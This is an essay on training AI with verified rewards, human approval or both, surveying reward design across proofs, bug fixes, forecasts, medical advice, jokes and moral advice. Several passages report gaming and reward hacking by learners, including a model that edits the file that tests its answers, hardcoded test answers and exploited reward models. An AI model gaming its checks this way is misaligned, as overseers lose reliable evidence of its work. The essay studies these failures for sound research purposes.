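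Human approval limits a learner less strictly than Silver and Sutton's impenetrable ceiling suggests. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each resulting situation, a learner that perfectly maximises reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert. It may do better because it can consider every available action at every step, while the expert may overlook the best one. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, the learner would match the best possible policy. The limit depends on how well the overseer can judge a step, and people can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of.

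Developers also have to choose how large each step is. A step that is too large can hide a complete hack, such as a program that checks for the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but there are more of them, and the overseer has to understand the purpose of each one.

### The premise in dispute

Both camps agree that judging strategies before their outcomes are known limits a learner to those whose value people can recognize. They disagree about what to infer when a strategy nobody understands earns a high score for its results.

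In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move, because the rules define winning exactly. Silver and Sutton expect to come close to that precision in other domains by grounding rewards in many signals and adjusting them when users object. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and that people can't be relied on to tell which, or even to notice that they need to ask. The loan model, for example, seemed to judge credit risk very well until someone changed the nationality on the form and found that it affected the decisions.

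Byrnes thinks that rewarding long-term results is dangerous, but also that the most capable systems will probably need long-term goals, so he finds MONA too limiting. If he is right, developers who train only on plans they understand will fall behind developers without that restriction.

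## Which tasks suit verified rewards, approval or both

Few tasks have rules for success as exact as those of Go. Whether developers should use verified rewards, human approval or both depends on the task's purpose and on what anyone can observe about the result.

### Five questions about a task

1. Does success consist in something apart from anyone's reaction? A repaired bridge holds or collapses whatever people think of the repair, but a joke that could amuse nobody has failed.
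2. Can someone observe success in time to train on it? A test suite finishes in seconds, while a diet may take years to show its effects.
3. Does the observation cover everything that the designers want?
4. Are failures during training harmless? A learner that learns from outcomes has to produce some bad ones, and somebody may have to live with them.
5. Can the learner influence the observation without succeeding, for instance by editing the tests that judge its work?

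If the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no, a verified reward is enough. If success depends on a reaction, the reward has to include that reaction. If the result comes too late, someone has to predict it. If the observation covers only part of what the designers want, approval can cover some of the rest. If failures do harm, someone has to approve actions beforehand, or training has to use simulations or records of past cases. If the learner can tamper with the observation, developers have to put the measuring instrument out of the learner's reach.

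| Task | Success apart from reactions? | Observable in time? | Observation covers everything? | Failures harmless? | Open to influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Only the formal statement | Yes | Hardly |
| Bug fix | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, on a test machine | Yes, if the learner can edit the tests |
| Forecast | Yes | Yes, for past events | Not the reasoning | Yes, until someone acts on it | Rarely |
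| Medical advice | Mostly | Often not | No | No | Yes, through patients' reports |
| Joke | No | Yes | One audience's laughter | Mostly | Yes |
| Letter of condolence | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| Moral advice | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Yes |

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a new diet takes a moment, but testing it takes years.

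He gives five criteria for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

Wei labels the first criterion "objective truth", but whether people agree on an answer is separate from whether the answer depends on their reactions. A whole audience can agree that a joke is funny, and experts can disagree about whether a diet lowers blood pressure. His fourth criterion is close to the question of coverage, except that a check can track quality well on today's responses and badly on those training will produce. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but a layperson can see only that the photos load, not whether the site leaks passwords.

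Wei's criteria don't cover harm during training or the learner's influence over the check, and the five questions leave out how many solutions a check can handle and whether it gives partial credit. They differ because Wei wants to know how fast a learner will improve on a measure, while the five questions are meant to establish whether the measure is the right thing to improve.

The law's predictions have held up well. Wei's best example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions, scores them and builds on the best, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more striking success of the same kind, and a proof checker gives no partial credit.

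Wei's evidence from benchmarks is weaker. He says that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with, and we can't tell from the record whether verifiability made the difference. "Proportional" is also too precise a word for the law, since nobody has a unit for either quantity. A combination lock is easy to check and possible to open, yet a learner that earns 0 for every wrong combination learns almost nothing about the right one.

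The most serious doubt about verifier's law concerns the word "solved". The models that listed eastbound trains by name had solved the task in the sense that their answers passed the check. The law predicts that AI will come to pass whatever checks people can easily run, and how much that is worth depends on the answers to the third and fifth questions.

Wei points out that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance, which matters for every task below. An answer key lets a program mark answers to a hard mathematics problem, and a good set of tests lets it check code.

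### A formal proof and a bug fix

Formal proof comes closest to needing only a verified reward. Once experts have vetted the formal statement, the proof checker's kernel determines whether a proof is valid, however persuasively it is written, and a failed proof harms nobody. Human approval becomes useful if the designers also want proofs that people can learn from, since a 17-million-line proof can be correct and explain very little.

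A bug fix looks similar, because tests can run in seconds. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the tests miss. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the software projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31.

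The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR used that figure as the baseline. If the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's patches, the model scored 50 per cent. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

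Maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Better tests could catch many faults of the first two kinds, but code quality is harder to test because it depends partly on what maintainers find clear. As models improved, their failures shifted towards quality. Claude 4 Opus did little better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were patches that worked but were badly written, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

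The opposite error, in which the tests fail a patch that the maintainers would have accepted, was rare. It occurred on only one of the 27 problems covered by the 31 patches that had failed the tests.

The study doesn't show a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments, and the newest models date from 2025. The maintainers worked without the automatic tools they normally use. Their verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since they refused almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. They rated about 85 per cent of those patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, which means that much of the disagreement was about minor fixes.

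For bug fixes, the tests should determine whether a patch works on the cases they cover, and maintainers' approval should count towards judging everything else about it. A patch that passes the tests is worth reviewing, but maintainers shouldn't accept it without reading it.

### Forecasts

Whether US inflation reached 4 per cent in a given month doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the forecast, but checking a forecast normally means waiting for the outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by asking a model about events that happened after its training text ends, so the outcomes were already known but still in the future for the model. They had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 draft questions, and kept 52,183.

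A past event can serve as a check only if the model hasn't already seen the outcome, so much of the work went into hiding the answers. More than 40 per cent of the questions that survived the first two rounds of selection contained the answer in their own text, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

The reward also needed care. The learner gave an answer and a confidence q. Chandak and colleagues used the calibration reward (RLCR) described earlier, but added a further 1 for a right answer:

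R = 2 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

Suppose the learner's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right. If it honestly states 10 per cent confidence, it earns an average of 0.01 under the calibration reward and 0.11 under the combined reward. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 under both. The small size of the calibration reward for such a guess seems to have mattered, because the model trained on that reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the model trained on the combined reward. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model badly overconfident.

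Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened, and tested it on 965 others. When the reward was the Brier score, where lower is better, the model's Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165 and its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057. A forecaster who answered 28.5 per cent to every question, the actual share of "yes" outcomes, would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Four other rewards that are also highest, on average, for an honest probability each beat the untrained model, but the scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.173, so rewards with the same ideal policy can still produce models that forecast differently after a training run of ordinary length.

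Agents can also train on live events. In Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026), an AI agent searches the web each evening and forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The system stores everything the agent did, looks up the results about 24 hours later, and then updates the agent. All three open models that the team trained became more accurate and better calibrated. The answers don't have to be hidden from the agent, because they don't exist yet, but the method favours questions that resolve within about a day.

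A forecast can be right by luck, so the outcome does not show whether the reasoning was sound. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened. Luck averages out over unrelated events, but hundreds of questions in one data set may depend on the same election. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, which it treats as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

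Forecasts suit verified rewards very well, as long as the forecaster can't affect the event. A widely read prediction that a bank will fail could help cause the failure. This can't happen when the forecaster is trained on past events, but it can still happen when the trained forecaster is used.

### Medical advice

A patient's health isn't a matter of what anyone thinks of the advice, but medical advice does badly on the other four questions. Benefits may take years to appear. A measured result such as lower blood pressure leaves out other things the patient cares about, such as whether the tablets cause dizziness or cost too much. Developers can't let a learner try out bad treatments on people. And an adviser that sounds optimistic enough may lead patients to report feeling better when their health hasn't improved.

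Using records of past patients avoids the harm, but the records don't show how each patient would have done under a different treatment. If doctors mostly gave a drug to the sickest patients, the drug may look dangerous in the records even if it helped. Trials that assign treatments at random solve this problem, but they are very expensive and work for only a limited range of questions.

A check can still cover parts of the task, such as calculating a dose, spotting a known interaction between two drugs or answering an exam question with a settled answer. The rest needs doctors' approval, above all to rule out gambles that could lead to rare disasters, which might never occur in a training run. The quality of doctors' approval depends on what they know, so they should see the test results and the patient's history as well as the learner's account of them. Where developers have data on many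 outcomes, they can use it to find out which doctors' judgements to trust.

The patient's own reaction also matters, because advice that a patient doesn't understand or believe may do no good. Wen and colleagues trained a model only on right answers to reading questions, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. Patients could ignore a medical adviser with the same weakness even when its advice was right.

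### A joke and a letter of condolence

A joke is told at least partly to get a reaction. On one view, a joke is funny if it tends to amuse its audience, so approval nearly amounts to success and a rater who laughs can hardly be wrong. On another view, a joke is funny if it merits amusement, whether or not it gets any, so approval counts only when the joke merits it.

Laughter alone can't be the standard even on the first view. People may laugh because others are laughing or because they have had a few drinks, and a tired rater may miss a pun. Someone who defines a funny joke by its tendency to amuse therefore has to add "in normal conditions", which rules out many such reactions. In practice, people who hold either view would collect much the same ratings, from attentive people in the intended audience who understand the references. The views differ over a joke that reliably amuses people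 but doesn't deserve to. That joke is a success for a comedian who only wants laughs tonight, but not for an editor choosing jokes for a collection.

Verified rewards are of little use for humor. A program can check that a limerick has five lines or that a joke doesn't copy a published one, but it can't check whether either is funny without predicting someone's reaction.

Approval has another weakness in creative work, because raters judge one response at a time. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to write stories, rewarding it when an AI judge preferred its story to a human one. They class this as a verifiable reward, but it is an approval reward with a model as the rater. About 30 per cent of the trained model's stories were overwritten, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of stories by people. Each ominous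 story may have deserved to win its comparison, but a reader who asks for ten stories probably doesn't want six of them to be ominous.

A letter of condolence is meant to produce a reaction, comfort, but comfort isn't all that makes it good. Suppose a chatbot helps a man write to a colleague's widow and invents a line about how often her husband spoke of her at work. She may treasure the letter, but her gratitude doesn't fit the facts, and she will probably feel betrayed if she learns the truth. The letter also has to express what the sender feels, and the recipient can't tell if a beautiful letter fails because he could never have meant it.

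So no single person is well placed to give the reward. The sender knows whether the letter is sincere, the widow knows whether it comforted her, and a paid rater knows neither. Asking the widow for a score would be cruel. The most practical reward is probably the sender's approval after a day or two, plus a check that names, dates and shared memories match what the sender provided. Raters who have been bereaved could help with tone. All these people would still be approving the letter in advance, and none of them is its recipient, so the reward will probably favour letters that impress bystanders.

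### What could check moral advice

People disagree about whether any facts make moral advice right or wrong. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Their opponents deny this in several ways, and each position implies a different kind of check on moral advice.

| View | What moral judgements answer to | What could serve as a check |
|---|---|---|
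| Naturalist realism | Facts open to ordinary investigation, such as facts about well-being | Measurements of those facts |
| Non-naturalist realism, which Parfit held | Moral truths that no experiment can detect | Careful reflection, which is evidence of the truth but can miss it |
| Relativism | The standards of a society or group | A study of what those standards are |
| Constructivism | What suitable people would agree to under fair conditions | A procedure that comes close to those conditions |
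| Expressivism | Attitudes, which moral judgements express instead of describing facts | Consistency, and the truth of the factual beliefs behind the attitudes |
| Error theory | Nothing, since moral claims aim at facts that don't exist | None for the moral part |

Only the naturalist can hope for an empirical check like a blood test. Even then, a survey might show that a policy made people happier, but not that happiness is what makes a policy right, which the naturalist's critics deny.

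A non-naturalist and a constructivist might both train a model on the considered verdicts of a careful and varied panel, but they would respond differently if the model came to disagree with it. The non-naturalist treats the panel's verdict as evidence, so the reward is an evidence-relative guide and the model could be right. The constructivist thinks a panel that met the conditions has settled the matter, so the reward is close to a definition of success and the model is wrong.

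Almost everyone can accept some checks on moral advice. Such advice often rests on ordinary facts, such as whether a will is valid or a child is in danger, and these can be checked. Advice that changes when the same options are listed in a different order is also faulty on any of these views.

### Attempts to make moral rewards verifiable

Several groups tried in 2025 and 2026 to train moral reasoning with rewards that resemble those used for mathematics. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 dilemmas about which people disagree, as a utilitarian, as a follower of duties and as someone concerned with good character, and recorded its choices. They then trained a small Qwen model with a reward that depended partly on making the choice recorded for its assigned theory. On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score, which compares its fit with the three theories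 on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for duties. The check is fact-relative about what Claude chose, but it doesn't test whether a utilitarian should have made that choice or whether the advice is good.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of signal in one training method. A mathematical answer earns a reward of 2.5 if a program finds it equal to the stored answer. A moral answer earns the same reward if a language model is confident that it meets the stated criteria. The update treats the two rewards alike, even though the second depends on a model's opinion.

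The most developed approach uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. *MoReBench* (2025) supplies more than 23,000 of them, written by people, for 1,000 moral scenarios. They cover how a response reasons and not only what it concludes, so different conclusions can score well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned them into a reward:

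r = (weight of the good features present ÷ total weight of good features) − (weight of the bad features present ÷ total weight of bad features).

Suppose a response has good features worth 4 points out of 6 and bad features worth 1 point out of 3. Its reward is 4/6 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Because the formula scales good and bad features separately, if a rubric lists only one bad feature, having that feature lowers the reward by 1, however small its weight.

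The best of five training methods raised a Qwen model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and a Llama model's from 0.44 to 0.69. Using GPT-5 to mark every response would have cost too much, so the team trained a small model to imitate its marking. The small model matched GPT-5 on 87 per cent of judgements about everyday dilemmas but only 69 per cent of those about reasoning within a given moral theory. The reward was therefore a prediction of how GPT-5 would judge whether a response met criteria that people had chosen.

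Those criteria have faults of their own. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examined the 11,450 criteria for MoReBench's 500 public dilemmas and found that 44 per cent broke the benchmark's rule to ask only for what most good responses would include. The exact share is uncertain because an AI model decided which criteria broke the rule. Some of the faulty criteria required one particular line of argument, and others combined two demands. After AI models rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same responses. A learner trained on the original wording would have lost reward for many reasonable answers and learned to follow one philosopher's line of argument.

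De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a formal check for a different purpose in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that a person in each one could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver can show that keeping a promise and preventing a harm conflict in a given case, but not which matters more. To judge that, a small Google model wrote eight answers to each dilemma and compared them itself, rewarding the better arguments.

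The training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3 per cent. On everyday disputes, it sided with whoever told the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent against 45.3). It accepted a user's slanted description more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. These results come from one small model, and the team trained each version only once. But the model became more consistent without judging better, which gives clear reason for caution about using consistency as the check, the one thing on which realists and their opponents could agree.

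Models trained without human labels are also often tested against human judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that a moral reward model trained without human labels reached 71 to 75 per cent accuracy, close to that of a version trained with them. "Accuracy" here means agreement with an existing collection of verdicts about social norms. A relativist might accept this agreement as a check, provided that the collection represents the right society, while a realist would count it as evidence at most.

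For now, training a model to give moral advice requires approval from several kinds of people, along with checks on the facts the advice relies on. A rubric can make the approval more systematic, but it doesn't turn it into verification.

### Separate stages and ranked passes

Most of these tasks call for both signals, and developers have several ways to combine them. The simplest is to use them on different prompts or at different times. DeepSeek's developers first trained R1 with automatic checks on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. A later stage of reinforcement learning kept those checks for reasoning prompts and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general ones. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. Keeping this period short limits how far the learner can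 exploit the reward models, but it doesn't correct either signal. Accurate checks on algebra don't change the score a reward model gives to a flattering answer to a medical question.

Another method uses approval to rank responses that the check treats alike. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, wanted to use a mathematics reward model that recognised far more of the right answers than a strict checker but also accepted far more wrong ones. They sort the responses to a problem into those that pass and those that fail, then rescale the reward model's scores within each set so that the lowest becomes s = 0 and the highest s = 1. The reward, before a further weight for harder problems, is

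(1 − β) + 2βs for a response that passes, and −α + 2αs for one that fails.

With α and β both at 0.1, passing responses receive between 0.9 and 1.1 and failing ones between −0.1 and 0.1, so a failing response always scores below a passing one, however well it reads. On problems whose answers are hard to check, a small Qwen model scored 66.3 with this combined reward, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

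The combined reward keeps some of the errors of both signals. A right answer that the checker rejects can earn at most 0.1, while a wrong answer that it accepts earns at least 0.9, and 1.1 if it is also the most persuasive. When every response fails the check, the reward model's scores alone determine which ones training strengthens. That may reinforce a right answer in an unusual format, or it may reinforce the most plausible mistake.

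### Adding human demonstrations

Damani and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, uses examples of human work where other methods use ratings. Alongside the learner, they train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the learner's responses from people's. The learner's reward is

R = V × D,

where V is 1 if the response passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the probability that the discriminator gives to a person having written it. Because the two are multiplied, a response that fails earns nothing for sounding human.

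In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent and the changes stayed about as small as those that people make. A learner rewarded only by the tests also became more accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. Keeping changes small addresses one complaint a maintainer might have, though no maintainer took part.

In a second experiment, the learner was supposed to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could also edit the file that tested its answers. When the test was the only reward, it stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the file. With the combined reward, it briefly began to cheat, but the discriminator learned to recognise edited files as machine-made, and cheating fell to about 1 per cent. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Another AI model wrote the examples used as human work, and one in ten of them cheated, so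 the method tolerated some bad examples.

For stories, where V came from the AI judge, the combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the judge alone produced slightly more wins but much less varied stories.

The discriminator judges whether a response looks like human work, not whether it is good. A wrong patch that passes the tests and resembles a typical human patch gets as much reward as a correct one. An excellent solution that no person would have written can lose reward, as AlphaGo's Move 37 would have.

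### Rubrics and trained judges

Rubrics can also bring approval closer to verification outside ethics. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues turn people's written comments into yes-or-no principles, such as whether a response is accurate or its code is readable. They train a reward model to decide whether a response satisfies a given principle. The reward model scored 81.4 per cent on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge responses, and led the ranking in September 2025. A Qwen model trained with it matched or beat OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three general benchmarks.

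A rubric sets the criteria before the response is written, so the response can't influence whether it is judged on, say, accuracy. It can still persuade the judge that it is accurate, because the judge has to read it to decide. A criterion like "mentions the side effects" leaves little room for persuasion, while "weighs the considerations fairly" leaves a lot.

Aggarwal and colleagues combine the signals in the opposite order. They first use verified rewards to train a language model as a judge, then use its comparisons to train the learner, including on instructions that have no single right answer. They report that this works better than either an ordinary reward model or a rule-based check. Because the judge has learned from cases with known answers, it should be harder to fool on similar cases. But learning to spot a bad derivation may not help it with a very different task, such as recognising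 a hollow letter of condolence.

### Which errors get through both

Requiring a response to pass a check and win approval works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a check accepts 20 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, while raters accept 40 per cent of wrong responses and reject 20 per cent of right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 8 per cent of wrong responses pass both, and 28 per cent of right ones fail at least one. Youden's index falls slightly, from 0.70 for the check alone to 0.64 for the two combined. Requiring both may still be worthwhile, because accepting wrong responses usually does more damage in training than rejecting right ones.

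If raters miss every error that the check misses, the combination still accepts 20 per cent of wrong responses and rejects more right ones, so adding the raters makes things worse. Something like this would probably have happened in Wen and colleagues' programming task, where the raters wrote tests much like the two easy ones that set the reward. METR's maintainers, by contrast, knew that the patches had passed the tests, and they read the code for other faults and found many. Training will also shift the learner towards errors that both signals accept, so if the combination accepts 8 per cent of wrong responses at the start, that share can grow.
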